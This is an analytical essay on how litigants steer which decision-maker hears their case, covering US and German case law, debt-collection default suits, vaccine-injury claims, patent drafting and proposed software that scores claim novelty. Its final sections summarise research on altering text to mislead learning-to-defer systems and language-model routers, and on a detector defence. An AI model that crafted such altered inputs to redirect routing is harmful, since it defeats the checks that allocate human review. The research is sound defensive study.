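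In 2011, Greg Knowles, a homeowner in Arkansas, sued the Standard Fire Insurance Company in state court for allegedly underpaying claims for storm damage. He sued on behalf of a class of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of policyholders and attached a signed promise that the class would not seek more than 5 million dollars. The company moved the case to federal court, where the trial judge calculated that the claims were worth just over that amount but sent the case back because of the promise.

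In *Standard Fire v. Knowles* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the judge should have ignored Knowles's promise that the class would seek less than 5 million dollars. Knowles could bind himself, but he could not give up other people's money before a court had approved him as their representative. The judge had to add up the value of the class members' claims and compare the total with 5 million dollars.

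Under the ruling, a single claimant may still ask for less to stay in a preferred court, because the promise binds the person who makes it, and that person gives up any money above the limit. Knowles tried to choose the court with a concession that cost him almost nothing, since his own claim was a tiny part of the total. Claim value is therefore a fairly robust criterion for routing cases when a claimant who understates it loses the difference. If a landlords' association brought one claim for 200 members, a promise to stay under the software's ceiling would raise the problem in *Knowles* again.

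### Deleting the part that sent the case elsewhere

Anastasia Wullschleger bought dog food sold only with a vet's prescription, and sued its maker, Royal Canin, in a Missouri state court. She claimed that the prescription requirement misled buyers into thinking the food was a regulated medicine. Most of her claims relied on Missouri law, but the complaint also invoked federal food and drug law, so Royal Canin moved the case to federal court. She then amended her complaint to remove every reference to federal law and asked to return to state court.

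In January 2025, in *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger*, the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the plaintiff. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that an amended complaint replaces the original, so a court must judge its power to hear the case by the new text. Once the federal claims were gone, the federal court lost the power to decide the state claims that had come with them. Under a 1988 decision, federal judges deciding whether to send such a case back could consider whether the plaintiff was manipulating the choice of court. They no longer have that discretion.

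The rule is different for the amount of money claimed. A plaintiff who sues someone from another state generally needs a claim worth more than 75,000 dollars for a federal court to hear it. If the defendant moves such a case from state to federal court and the plaintiff then lowers the claim to 70,000 dollars, the case stays in federal court. Kagan kept that exception because changing a number is easy, and federal judges would otherwise have to keep recalculating.

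Wullschleger's deletion worked, but it meant giving up her federal arguments. If she had put them back later, Royal Canin could have removed the case again. An escalation rule could allow a similar exchange. Suppose the software sends the tenant's deposit claim to a judge because she challenged the landlord's pricing app. If she would rather have 650 pounds this week than a ruling on apps in nine months, it seems reasonable to let her withdraw the challenge and return to the software, provided she can't raise the challenge again on appeal.

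Letting her see the software's answer first is dangerous because she could leave out the app, learn that the software would award her only 400 pounds, and then add the app to get a fresh decision from a judge. Wullschleger changed her claim before any court had ruled on its merits, so she had no such preview.

### Asking what a claim is really about

Courts can also refuse to take a claimant's wording at face value. A primary school in Michigan would not let in the trained service dog of Ehlena Fry, a girl with cerebral palsy, saying she already had a human aide. Her parents sued under two general laws against disability discrimination. The school argued that they should first have gone through an administrative procedure for disputes about the education of disabled children. Congress had required families to use that procedure before suing under other laws if they wanted relief that the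 special-education law also offered.

In *Fry v. Napoleon Community Schools* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the special procedure applies if the "gravamen" of a family's complaint, meaning what it is really about, is that the school failed to provide a suitable education. Kagan, again writing for the Court, told judges to look at substance, "setting aside any attempts at artful pleading". Whether the complaint contains the word "education" doesn't by itself decide whether the family must use the procedure.

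She suggested asking whether the child could have brought essentially the same claim against a public theatre or library, and whether an adult at the school, such as a visitor or employee, could have brought it. If both answers are yes, the claim is probably about discrimination. Both answers are yes for a pupil in a wheelchair who sues because the building has no ramp. Both are no for a pupil with a learning disability who sues for lack of help in mathematics, since libraries aren't expected to teach maths. Judges may also look at the history of the dispute. A family that began the special procedure and then abandoned it may have seen its complaint as one about education.

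The questions are easy to apply to clear cases but hard to apply to those in between. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, refused to endorse them. He thought they would mislead judges wherever the laws overlap, because a single failure can be both bad education and discrimination. Two appeals decisions from late 2017 suggest he had a point. In *J.S. v. Houston County*, an aide had repeatedly taken a boy with cerebral palsy out of class and left him in the school's weight room. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that this affected his education but let him sue directly for discrimination. In *Wellman v. Butler Area School District*, a pupil's complaints included how his school had treated him after he injured his head playing football in gym class. The Third Circuit treated the whole dispute as one about education, so the special procedure applied to all of it.

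The facts of the two cases differ, so they do not prove that judges disagree about the test. To measure how predictable the test is, one could give the same complaints to many judges separately and count how often they reach the same answer. A lawyer advising a family in a middle case would still struggle to forecast the result. That uncertainty makes careful wording less likely to work, because the judge may look past it. It also leaves an honest family unsure which route to take, and they could lose months on the wrong one.

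The Supreme Court later held, in *Luna Perez v. Sturgis Public Schools* (2023), that a family need not use the special procedure if it asks for a remedy that the education law does not provide, such as compensation. A judge can now often decide whether the procedure applies by reading what the family asks for. This rule is more predictable than the one in *Fry*, and it lets a family avoid the procedure by asking only for money. The family then gives up, at least in that suit, the extra teaching that it could have won through the procedure.

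A gravamen test for the tenant might ask whether the dispute would exist if the landlord had used a surveyor's estimate instead of an app. If she would still argue that the carpet was worn out, her claim is about wear and tear. If her only complaint is that she can't check how the app reached its figure, her claim is about the app. The answer depends on her reasons for suing, so writing more about software doesn't change it. But someone must understand the dispute well enough to apply the test, and a surveyor's reasoning may be just as hard to check, so some cases will still be unclear.

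### Fixing the judge in advance

Article 101 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids the state from taking anyone away from their lawful judge ("gesetzlicher Richter"). The Federal Constitutional Court interprets this to require general rules that determine as clearly as possible, before any case arrives, which judge will hear it. The main worry is that a government or a court president might steer a case to a friendly judge.

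Before each year begins, a committee of judges in each court writes a plan for allocating cases. The plan may assign them by subject, by the first letter of the defendant's surname or in rotation as they arrive. The committee can change it during the year only for reasons such as overload or a judge's long absence. In 1997 the Constitutional Court extended the principle to chambers with more judges than a case needs, so they must also decide in advance which judges hear which cases.

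The German approach doesn't depend on chance. A claimant who knows the plan may know exactly which chamber will hear a suit against Mr Schmidt, but can't do much to change it because the chamber depends on the defendant's name. A claimant suing both Schmidt and Ahrens, however, might name first whichever defendant leads to the chamber they prefer, so the plan should state whose name counts.

The rule also leaves a large gap because it fixes only the judge within a court, not the court itself. Under section 35 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a claimant may choose any court that has jurisdiction over the case. Patent owners favour Düsseldorf, Munich and Mannheim. People suing over online publications could long file almost anywhere in Germany, because a website is available everywhere, and many chose courts with a reputation for helping claimants. In 2020 parliament narrowed that choice for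 certain claims of unfair competition online. So Germany has forum shopping too, but once claimants have chosen a court, they can game much less.

German courts have not had to decide how this principle applies to a novelty score, and lawyers there would probably first ask whether software can be a lawful judge. If a court used such a score, a fixed model with a published threshold would at least meet the requirement that the rule be set in advance. A language model that gave different answers to the same text on different days would be harder to defend. So would a threshold that the court raised whenever its judges were busy, because a claim's route would then depend on when it arrived.

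### Which features claimants exploited

Three features recur in the cases where claimants succeeded: they controlled the fact that decided where the case went, they thought they knew what the result would be there, and they could easily try again if it went wrong. Patent owners who filed in Waco before the order had the first two, because they chose the courthouse, it had only one judge, and his methods were public. They did not need to retry, because the first attempt always worked. The 13 parallel suits relied on the third feature instead, because the lawyer could not control any single draw.

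Claimants gained less from controlling the fact that decided where their case went when they had to give something up to use it. A claimant suing alone can keep a case in state court by asking for less money, but then can't recover the rest. Wullschleger got her case back to state court by giving up her federal arguments. But opening a small office in East Texas cost a patent owner very little compared with what a favourable court could be worth.

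If a novelty score decided which cases went to a human judge, claimants could control the score through the text they write, and cheap AI drafting would make repeated attempts almost free. The biggest difference from patent owners' choice of court is in what a party can know. Patent owners knew the judge they were trying to reach. A claimant facing an automated adjudicator may know nothing about the judge but is more likely to know what the software will do, because the claimant can run the case through a simulator or buy a forecast.

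That knowledge is valuable on its own. In the earlier example, reaching a judge was worth 1,000 pounds, before the fee, to a claimant seeking 10,000. If she learns beforehand that the software will reject her claim, and she still has a 0.40 chance of winning before a judge, reaching one is worth 4,000 pounds. If she learns that the software will accept her claim, she has a reason to describe the dispute as routine.

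## How are unusual or weak claims made to look routine?

Making an unusual case look routine leaves much less evidence than forum shopping, which shows up in court statistics as a cluster of cases in one place. A litigant who overstates a case's novelty ends up in front of a judge, who may notice that the dispute is ordinary. But if a litigant understates it, the software decides the case, and perhaps no person ever reads the file. If the opponent doesn't answer, or doesn't know that the case was unusual, nobody complains, and the records show a fast decision and no appeal, just as they would for a truly routine case.

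Complaint and appeal rates therefore can't measure the problem. Researchers would have to reopen a sample of closed cases and look for what the winner left out, and few have done so. The nearest evidence comes from American debt collection, a compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, and patent applications. People do the sorting in all three, so any lesson for software is an inference.

Some of this evidence concerns weak claims rather than novel ones. For example, a company may file an ordinary debt suit without any proof of the debt. But a claimant can disguise either kind of claim in the same way, by filing the standard document and leaving out whatever would make a judge look more closely.

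### Debt suits that nobody answers

Banks and other lenders sell unpaid accounts to companies called debt buyers, for an average of 4 cents per dollar owed, according to American Banker's *FTC Blames Banks for Faulty Debt Collection Docs*. If the debtor doesn't pay, the buyer can sue. Debt buyers file these suits in bulk, often from a template in which little changes except the name, account number and sum. Each copy would get a novelty score close to zero, even if there was something wrong with the underlying debt.

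Few defendants respond to debt suits. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Effects of Debt Lawsuits on Civil Courts—and Consumers—Obscured by Lack of Data* (2020) reports that courts issued default judgments in more than 70 percent of debt suits in the places that keep figures. The plaintiff wins a default judgment because the defendant did not take part, so it is not a ruling on the merits. More than 90 percent of the defendants had no lawyer, while nearly all plaintiffs did. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) reports that in Texas, the only state with full statewide data, debt claims more than doubled between 2014 and 2018 and reached 30 percent of civil cases.

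Participation is lower still in some states. The Debt Collection Lab, a research group, found in a 2024 analysis that only 4 percent of people sued for debt in Oregon took part in the case. In its paper on California, it found that about 6 percent filed a response, which costs $225.

Judges do little to make up for a defendant's absence. Law360's *Is Now The Time To Reform How Courts Handle Debt Cases?* summarises Pew's finding that courts generally may not investigate the merits themselves, so judges often rubber-stamp claims. Only 11 states required collectors to produce documents proving the debt when the consumer was absent. In the federal courts and many state courts, a clerk can enter a default judgment for a fixed sum based on the plaintiff's affidavit, without involving a judge. This process is already close to automated adjudication.

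### What the template left out

In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, published the first large study of the debt-buying industry. It covered more than 5,000 portfolios containing nearly 90 million accounts, with a face value of $143 billion. According to an FTC analysis cited by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, only 6 percent of the accounts that some of the largest buyers bought in 2009 came with any documentation. Banks regularly disclaimed the accuracy of the files they sold, and sometimes sold debts that were past the time limit for suing. In most states a court will not apply that limit unless the defendant raises it, so a suit over an expired debt succeeds if the defendant doesn't answer.

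When consumers did dispute a debt, the buyers verified it only about half the time. According to Public Citizen, another consumer group, that left about 500,000 disputed debts a year unverified.

Narita, writing on a debt-industry website, objects that the FTC's report contains no evidence that any buyer used inaccurate information. He has a point, since a debt without paperwork may still be real, and many of the people who don't respond presumably owe the money. But a buyer without documents often can't tell whether it has the right person and the right amount, and neither can a court that sees only the template.

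The template usually needs a sworn statement from someone who has checked the records, and some companies produced these in bulk too. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing reported that former bank employees had been told to "go ahead and sign" affidavits without documents to support them. In *Midland Funding v. Brent*, a federal case in Ohio, an employee of a debt buyer testified that he signed between 200 and 400 computer-generated affidavits a day. In 2009 the judge found that the affidavit in this case was false because the employee had no personal knowledge of the account. This came out only because the defendant, Andrea Brent, fought the suit and countersued.

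Six years later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took action against the two largest debt buyers, Encore Capital and Portfolio Recovery Associates. It found that they had filed suits without intending to prove many of the debts, and had won most of the suits by default. The companies settled without admitting the findings.

The cost of proof helps to explain the practice. Suppose that getting the contract and statements for one account costs 30 dollars (an invented figure). Documenting 100 accounts before filing would cost 3,000 dollars. If only six defendants respond, as in California, a company can file all 100 cases on the template, then either spend 180 dollars on the six files it needs or drop those cases and spend nothing.

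An automated adjudicator trained on these records would learn to treat missing documents as normal in a successful claim, because most of its examples would be undocumented claims that succeeded. The outcomes would not distinguish plaintiffs who had a good case from those whose opponents did not appear.

### What changed when courts asked for documents

California's Fair Debt Buying Practices Act, which applies to debts sold since the start of 2014, requires debt buyers to hold certain records before suing and to submit them before they can get a default judgment. The Center for Responsible Lending (2020) found that total filings and filings by the top debt buyers fell afterwards, and judged that the law had a modest positive effect. But default rates, the share of defendants with lawyers and the amount of missing documentation still favoured collectors.

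The study compares one state before and after the law, so it can't show how much of the fall in filings the law caused. Some large banks cut back their sales of bad debts at about the same time, which would have reduced lawsuits anyway. The missing documents are more informative, because they suggest that a documentation rule does little unless someone checks each file and refuses judgment when papers are missing. Software would be good at that check but worse at noticing that an attached statement belonged to a different person with the same name.

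Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* used a stronger design. It compared changes over time in places with more and less consumer protection, using 190,085 completed cases from 2020 to 2022 in four jurisdictions. But its most striking figure is that defendants with lawyers were 91.1 percent less likely to suffer a default judgment. That is partly true by definition, because a default happens when nobody responds and a lawyer's first job is to respond. People with a good defence may also be more likely to look for a lawyer. Giving every defendant a lawyer would probably have a smaller effect on who finally wins.

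### Shoulder injuries and the vaccine table

The debt buyers' opponents were mostly absent, but in the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays Americans injured by vaccines, the federal government is the opponent and appears in every case.

People seeking compensation for a vaccine injury in the United States file a petition in the Court of Federal Claims, where officials called special masters decide it. An official table lists certain injuries for each vaccine and how soon symptoms must start. If the petitioner's injury matches an entry, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to prove another cause. Otherwise, the petitioner has to prove causation, usually with expert witnesses. The table therefore works like a routing criterion, and a petitioner with an unusual injury does much better if it resembles a listed one.

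In January 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added "shoulder injury related to vaccine administration" to the table, but only for petitions filed after the rule took effect (HHS, 2017). The new administration's freeze on regulations delayed that date from 21 February by a month (HHS, 2021). To qualify, a petitioner needs pain that began within 48 hours of the injection, in a shoulder with no earlier trouble, and no other condition that would explain it.

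Someone whose shoulder began to hurt five days after a flu jab has a reason to remember the pain starting after two. The date can be hard to check because many people wait weeks to see a doctor, and the doctor may record only that the pain followed a vaccination.

The listing poorly explains the growth in claims, because much of it came earlier, when petitioners had no presumption to aim for. However, HHS had proposed the listing in 2015, so lawyers could see it coming. Government researchers led by Elisabeth Hesse counted 476 petitions from 2010 to 2016 that the programme's medical reviewers had accepted as this injury. The number rose from 2 in 2011 to 227 in 2016, before the listing. The programme's own statistics show a similar pattern for petitions of all kinds, which rose from about 630 in the 2014 fiscal year to about 1,120 in 2016, then stayed between roughly 1,190 and 1,280 a year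 until 2020. By then shoulder injuries made up about half of new petitions, so they may have kept growing while other claims fell.

### The attempt to take it off again

In July 2020, HHS's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2020) proposed removing the injury from the table. *Opportunities to Modernize the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, a commentary by the consultancy Avalere Health, explains the main argument, which was that newer research suggested the injury usually comes from a badly placed needle and not from the vaccine itself. It also describes a programme under strain, with a wait of nearly ten months for the first medical review and a legal limit of eight special masters. The government's case was mostly about what causes the injury and did not depend on petitioners lying.

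HHS's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2021) made the removal final on 21 January 2021, a day after a new president took office. The new administration postponed the change to 23 April, proposed in March to cancel it, and cancelled it effective 22 April, so the removal never took effect (Sands Anderson, *Rescission of Revisions to the Vaccine Injury Table*, 2021).

Petitions rose to about 2,060 in the 2021 fiscal year and fell by half the next year. The removal would have applied only to later petitions, so people with shoulder injuries had a strong reason to file before the deadline, which probably explains much of the rise. They responded to the rule by choosing when to file rather than how to describe the injury.

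The rival explanation for the longer growth is that doctors and lawyers had begun to recognise a real injury, and another study led by Hesse supports it. Among nearly 3 million people who had a flu vaccination, the researchers estimated about 7.8 extra cases per million of shoulder bursitis, a painful inflammation near the joint. At roughly 150 million flu vaccinations a year, that makes about 1,170 cases, though the uncertainty is wide, from about 330 to 2,000. Not everyone with bursitis is ill for long enough to claim, but real injuries alone could account for most of the shoulder petitions.

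None of this shows how many petitioners adjusted their story to fit the 48-hour limit. Researchers could test for this by comparing the onset times that petitioners gave before and after 2017. If people were adjusting, the later onset times would cluster just inside the limit. Two safeguards keep such adjustments down. A special master may not rule for a petitioner whose claims aren't supported by medical records or a medical opinion, and HHS doctors review the petitions.

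### Patent applications that avoid strict examiners

Patent applicants must convince the office that their invention is new, yet it can help them to make its subject look ordinary.

*An Old Trick in the Patent Book* (Crouch, 2026) describes how Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone application in 1876 under the title "Improvement in Telegraphy" and received the patent three weeks after filing. The US government later alleged that he had worded the application vaguely on purpose, and that the examiner did not realise it covered the transmission of speech and so never searched for earlier work on that. The patent survived the litigation, so this remains an allegation, but it shows how an unusual claim could pass as a routine one.

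The US Patent and Trademark Office sends each application to an art unit, a group of examiners who handle one technology. Allowance rates differ greatly between units. IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* (2012) listed ten units that dealt with business methods (class 705). Two of its percentages use the wrong total, but its counts give an allowance rate of 4 percent in the strictest unit (18 allowed, 415 abandoned) and 42 percent in the most generous (449 allowed, 625 abandoned). The units receive different inventions, so differences between examiners may not explain the whole gap.

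Patent lawyers openly discuss how to get applications assigned to a favorable examining unit. IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* (2020) says drafting "greatly influences" the choice of unit, which in many cases nearly determines whether a patent will ever issue. IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* (2017) describes one method, which is to stress the technical side of the invention in the title, abstract and first claim. Crouch calls the practice "targeted drafting" and notes that companies sell tools that predict the unit and suggest wording.

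From around 2000 to 2011, this sorting resembled an escalation rule because the USPTO required two or more examiners to evaluate a class 705 application before allowing it (Chien, 2019, *Rigorous Policy Pilots the USPTO Could Try*). Applicants who kept their applications out of that class avoided the additional review.

The legal scholars Allison and Hunter expected applicants to do so, because patent lawyers had earlier presented software as hardware when it was unclear whether software could be patented at all. *Patent Examination Priorities* (Meurer 2009) reports that they had too little data from after the change to tell whether this happened. Their figures did suggest that the patent office was moving applications out of class 705, perhaps to avoid the extra work. The US Board of Immigration Appeals has a similar reason to call its cases routine, as would an agency that counts how many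 cases its software closes without a judge.

### Is it steering or just better drafting?

A second episode, with larger numbers, followed the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, which made it harder to patent abstract ideas merely carried out on a computer. Managing IP's *US business method patent applications fall 52.4% after Alice* reports that class 705 filings fell by about half over the following year. Applicants could have given up on weak inventions, described the same inventions differently, or added technical detail because the law now demanded it. Only the second would clearly be steering, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

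Chien, Halkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Parsing the Impact of Alice and the PEG*, looked for a sign that big companies with expensive lawyers were steering applications away from the units that *Alice* had made difficult. They found no evidence that small applicants made up a growing share of those who remained, as they would if big companies were leaving. This counts against the idea that steering is a privilege of large firms, but the result would be the same if large and small applicants steered equally, or if nobody did.

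General trends in drafting also make steering harder to detect. In *The Expanding Patent Document*, Crouch (2026) expected to find that patents changed abruptly in 2014 or 2015, as lawyers added technical detail to satisfy *Alice*, but found that the trend towards fewer claims and more words had started earlier. When the patent office studied how *Alice* affected rejections, it limited its sample by filing date to exclude applicants who might have changed their behaviour in response to the ruling, according to Law360's *Assessing 6 Years of Court And USPTO Alice Interpretations* (2020). That was sensible for studying examiners, but it removed the applications that would show steering.

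No published study appears to separate steering from ordinary redrafting. To do so, researchers could give the same inventions to two groups of patent lawyers, ask only one group to avoid class 705, and have the office's classifiers sort the drafts. For now, the evidence consists of lawyers' advice and vendors' marketing, which shows that people try to steer applications but not how often they succeed.

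The choice of examiner within a unit used to be close to random. *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs* (2024), a statistics paper since revised, cites 2026 research co-written by de Grazia on a newer system that matches applications to examiners' earlier work and has effectively ended that randomness. In principle, an applicant could now also target a lenient examiner by writing an application that resembles the examiner's past cases. This is an inference from how the system works, and there is no evidence yet that anyone does it.

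### The duty to disclose adverse authority

American lawyers already have a duty that might seem to prevent all this. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids a lawyer to make a false statement of fact or law to a court or to offer evidence the lawyer knows is false. It also requires the lawyer to disclose legal authority if

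- it comes from the controlling jurisdiction,
- the lawyer knows that it is directly adverse to the client's position, and
- the opposing lawyer has not already disclosed it.

Suppose a state's highest court has ruled that debt buyers must prove every sale of the account since the original lender. A lawyer who asks a judge in that state for judgment without such proof has to mention the ruling, because the defendant has no lawyer to do it. This duty matters most when the other side is absent, but it is also hardest to enforce then, because nobody in the courtroom is likely to notice the omission.

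The duty to disclose controlling authority does much less to stop a lawyer from hiding novelty, because a novel case is often one that no controlling authority covers. No court has ruled on the letting company's membership-fee clause, so its lawyer has nothing to disclose. The lawyer would not have to disclose a decision against a similar clause by a court in the next state, because that decision isn't controlling. The duty works better against a lawyer who overstates novelty, since that usually means ignoring a binding decision that settles the question.

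The rule also doesn't generally require a lawyer to volunteer unhelpful facts. The company's lawyer need not point out that the clause is new, or that a thousand other tenants have signed it. Rule 3.3(d) makes an exception for ex parte proceedings, in which the court hears only one side. There the lawyer must tell the court all the material facts, helpful or not. The official comment gives an emergency order as an example. One could argue that a default judgment is just as one-sided, but the usual answer is that the defendant received notice and could have come.

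Patent applicants have a wider duty. Because no opponent takes part, they and their lawyers must disclose everything they know that is material to whether the invention deserves a patent. But even this duty concerns the invention and the earlier work, so it doesn't determine which true description an applicant puts in the title.

Rule 3.3 binds only lawyers. People who represent themselves may not lie to a court, and in federal court they must have a reasonable basis for what they file, but they have no comparable duty to look up and report the law against them. The same goes for a company employee who fills in an online claim form where the rules allow it. It is also unclear whether an automated adjudicator is a "tribunal" under the rule. The Model Rules' definition includes courts and arbitrators in binding arbitration, so a service in which a human arbitrator signs the award probably qualifies,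 but software that decides alone fits the definition less clearly.

### Who is best placed to do it

To pass off an unusual case as routine, a party has to know that the case is unusual and face an opponent who doesn't. A vaccine petitioner usually has neither advantage. A shoulder injury claim is often the person's first and only one, while the government's doctors and lawyers have handled hundreds of them. A patent applicant knows the invention better than anyone, but a technically trained examiner searches for earlier work regardless of the title.

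Debt buyers know what is missing from their files, and most of the people they sue don't answer. The evidence shows that little would have stopped them from using templates to avoid close review by judges. It doesn't show that they chose templates for that reason, since templates are also the cheapest way to file.

A repeat player can also drop its claims against the few opponents who notice that the claims are not routine. Suppose that the letting company brings 1,000 claims of 900 pounds in a year under its membership-fee clause, and that 6 percent of the tenants respond, as in the California debt cases. If one in ten of those realises that no court has ruled on the clause, six tenants will raise the point. The company can drop those six claims, giving up 5,400 pounds, and the software will decide the other 994, worth 894,600 pounds, without a judge seeing the clause.

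## Can software that scores novelty be steered by the text it reads?

The court clerks and patent examiners who dealt with templates and careful titles could ask for another document, but software that sorts claims on arrival has little beyond what the parties wrote. Most research on how text can mislead such software uses ordinary questions and images instead of legal documents, though a few recent studies test how legal answers change when the facts stay the same.

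### Teaching software when to hand over a case

A novelty score measures how unlike past cases a new one is, which does not show whether the software would decide it wrongly. Learning to defer addresses that second question. It trains a model either to decide a case itself or to pass it to an expert, depending on which choice is likely to cost less. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave an influential version, in which the system tries to minimise the average over all cases of

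cost = *L*(software) if the software decides, or *L*(expert) if it defers

Each *L* is the harm done by that decision-maker's mistakes, and *L*(expert) can include the price of the expert's time. Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and a judge's time costs *c*. If the software has a chance *s* of being right and the judge has a chance *j*, the case should go to the judge when

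1 − *s* > (1 − *j*) + *c*

If demands on the judge's time are ignored, the best rule is to defer whenever the judge is more likely than the software to be right, as Mozannar and Sontag prove.

Suppose a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and using a judge's time counts as a loss of 0.10. In a routine deposit claim, the software might have a 0.93 chance of being right and the judge 0.95. The expected loss is 0.07 with the software and 0.15 with the judge, so the software keeps the claim. If the claim depends on the landlord's pricing app, the chances might be 0.60 and 0.85. The expected losses are then 0.40 and 0.25, so the claim goes to the judge. A strangely worded claim with an easy answer would stay with the software under this rule, but a plain novelty score might send it to the judge.

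The system has to learn *s* and *j* from examples with known answers. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on already labelled photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, but a novel legal case has no settled answer. A court could use appeal results as a substitute, but few small claims are appealed.

They also recommend training the two parts together, so that the software concentrates on cases the expert handles less well. This makes good use of limited software, but it could make understating novelty more harmful. If the software has learned little about untested contract clauses because judges handle them, a letting company that disguises a dispute over such a clause as one about cleaning costs will have its case decided by software that is especially weak on the real issue.

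The method assumes that all cases come from one fixed source and does not account for people rewriting a case to get a different result. If the tenant adds five paragraphs about the app, the software's estimate of *s* may fall even though the carpet is just as worn. The rule then escalates a claim that the software would have decided correctly.

### What happens when people know the threshold

Strategic classification is the study of rules that sort people who can change their features once they know the rule. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters set out the idea in a 2016 paper of that name, which treats sorting as a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule, and then each person changes the features the rule uses if the gain makes the change worthwhile. If a school admitted pupils partly by the number of books at home, parents would soon buy books,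 whether or not anybody read them.

Suppose a court escalates every claim with a novelty score of 0.5 or more. It receives 1,000 routine claims with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, and 100 novel ones with scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. If nobody changes their behavior in response to the rule, the court escalates all of the novel claims and none of the routine ones.

Now suppose that reaching a judge is worth 100 pounds to each claimant, and that rewording costs 40 pounds for each 0.1 added to the score. A claimant will then pay to raise the score by up to 0.25, so all 375 routine claims that start at 0.25 or higher can cross the line. The judge receives 475 claims, of which only 21 percent are novel.

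A designer who expects routine claimants to reword their claims can raise the threshold to just above 0.65, where rewording is no longer worth the money for any of them. The sorting is then correct again, but only if the roughly 37 people with novel claims that score between 0.5 and 0.65 spend up to 60 pounds each on rewording. Those who don't know about the threshold, or can't afford to reword, stay with the software.

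Cheaper drafting makes this worse. If raising the novelty score by 0.1 costs 20 pounds, the threshold has to rise to about 0.9, and practically every honest litigant with a novel claim must pay to reach it, some of them 80 pounds. If it costs 10 pounds, a routine claimant can afford to go from the bottom of the scale to the top, so no threshold separates routine claimants from those with novel claims.

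Hardt and his co-authors show that a designer can compute a nearly optimal rule in advance when the cost of changing features has a simple enough form. But the designer has to know that cost, and it differs between litigants. A letting company that rewrites one template for a thousand claims does almost no work per claim, while a tenant has to work out what to write for a single claim.

### Does it help to keep the rule secret?

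Keeping the threshold unpublished is an obvious response, but Colombia's experience suggests that it may work for only a few years. In the 1990s the government began using a score from 0 to 100, based on interviews about matters such as housing and schooling, to decide which households were poor enough for welfare programmes. The usual cut-off in cities was 47. A 2011 study by the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover examined interview records from 1994 to 2003. In the early years the distribution of scores was smooth across the cut-off. After local officials learned the formula in the late 1990s, scores bunched just below the cut-off and dropped sharply in number just above it.

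The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials were lowering scores to win votes. Households also had an interest in low scores, but the timing fits the officials better, since they had just received the formula. Camacho and Conover also found that some politicians had timed the interviews around local elections before the formula got out, so secrecy had protected the score but not the interview process.

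A court could look for the same sign by plotting its novelty scores. A cluster of claims just above the threshold and a gap just below it would suggest that people were writing to reach the threshold, though the plot would not show which claims were honest.

In a field experiment in Kenya, described in the 2020 paper *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tried the opposite approach of disclosing the rule and designing it to withstand disclosure. They gave more than 1,500 people a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some lenders do to judge credit. They first paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, such as how many calls they made, to learn how hard each habit was to change. They then built a rule that gave less weight to habits that were easy to fake.

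In the next stage, participants could earn money if the app classified them in a certain way, and some of them saw the rule. When people knew the rule, a rule built to expect manipulation predicted their real characteristics better than an ordinary machine-learning rule did. But a rule that gives less weight to an informative habit predicts less well if nobody cheats. The rewards in Kenya were also small. Someone with 10,000 pounds at stake would put in much more effort, and a court would need its own measure of how easily litigants can change each feature of a claim.

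A court has less freedom than a welfare ministry to keep its formula secret. People who are denied a human judge will want to know why, and a secret threshold would be hard to reconcile with Germany's lawful-judge principle. The US Board of Immigration Appeals still issues some orders without reasons, but its standards for sorting cases are public.

Keeping the routing rule secret also works less well against the litigants who most need watching. A company that files a thousand claims a year can see which ones reached a judge and compare their wording. A tenant with one claim can't, so secrecy may leave the company knowing more about the rule than the tenant does.

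Publishing an explanation of each decision doesn't fully solve the problem either if a language model writes it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested models on completing American court decisions by choosing the right holding from five. When the name of the precedent in the excerpt was replaced with a placeholder, the chosen holding changed in at most 21.7 percent of cases, and for one model it never changed. The surrounding text may have been enough to identify the right answer, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored precedent. But a model's citing a case doesn't show that the case affected the result. An escalation decision may likewise cite "similarity to settled case law" that had no effect on the result, and a litigant would struggle to challenge it.

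### Tests on systems that choose who answers

Computer scientists have begun to test such systems against deliberate attempts to mislead them. Two studies, neither of which uses legal text, show that altering an input can change where the system sends it, in either direction.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, report that existing deferral systems are highly vulnerable, both to changes that send a case to a worse decision-maker and to changes that send it to a chosen one. They also suggest that a specialist paid per case, or an accomplice, can profit by steering more cases to that specialist. A private arbitration service that pays human arbitrators per escalated case would create the same incentive.

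The other study concerns language-model routers, which read a user's question and send it to a cheap model or an expensive one. Much like an escalation rule, a router is meant to reserve the expensive decision-maker for difficult questions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested four routers and found that altered text could redirect questions in either direction. Sending simple questions to the expensive model was generally easier than sending hard ones to the cheap model. If novelty software behaved similarly, overstating novelty would be easier than understating it, but nobody has shown that it does.

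They also built a defence, a separate detector trained on examples of honest and altered questions. Before the router sees a new question, the detector compares it with a few honest ones and takes a majority vote. In their tests it caught practically every known attack. They give the average rate of false alarms, meaning honest questions flagged as altered, as below 2.5 percent in their introduction and below 4 percent in their conclusion.

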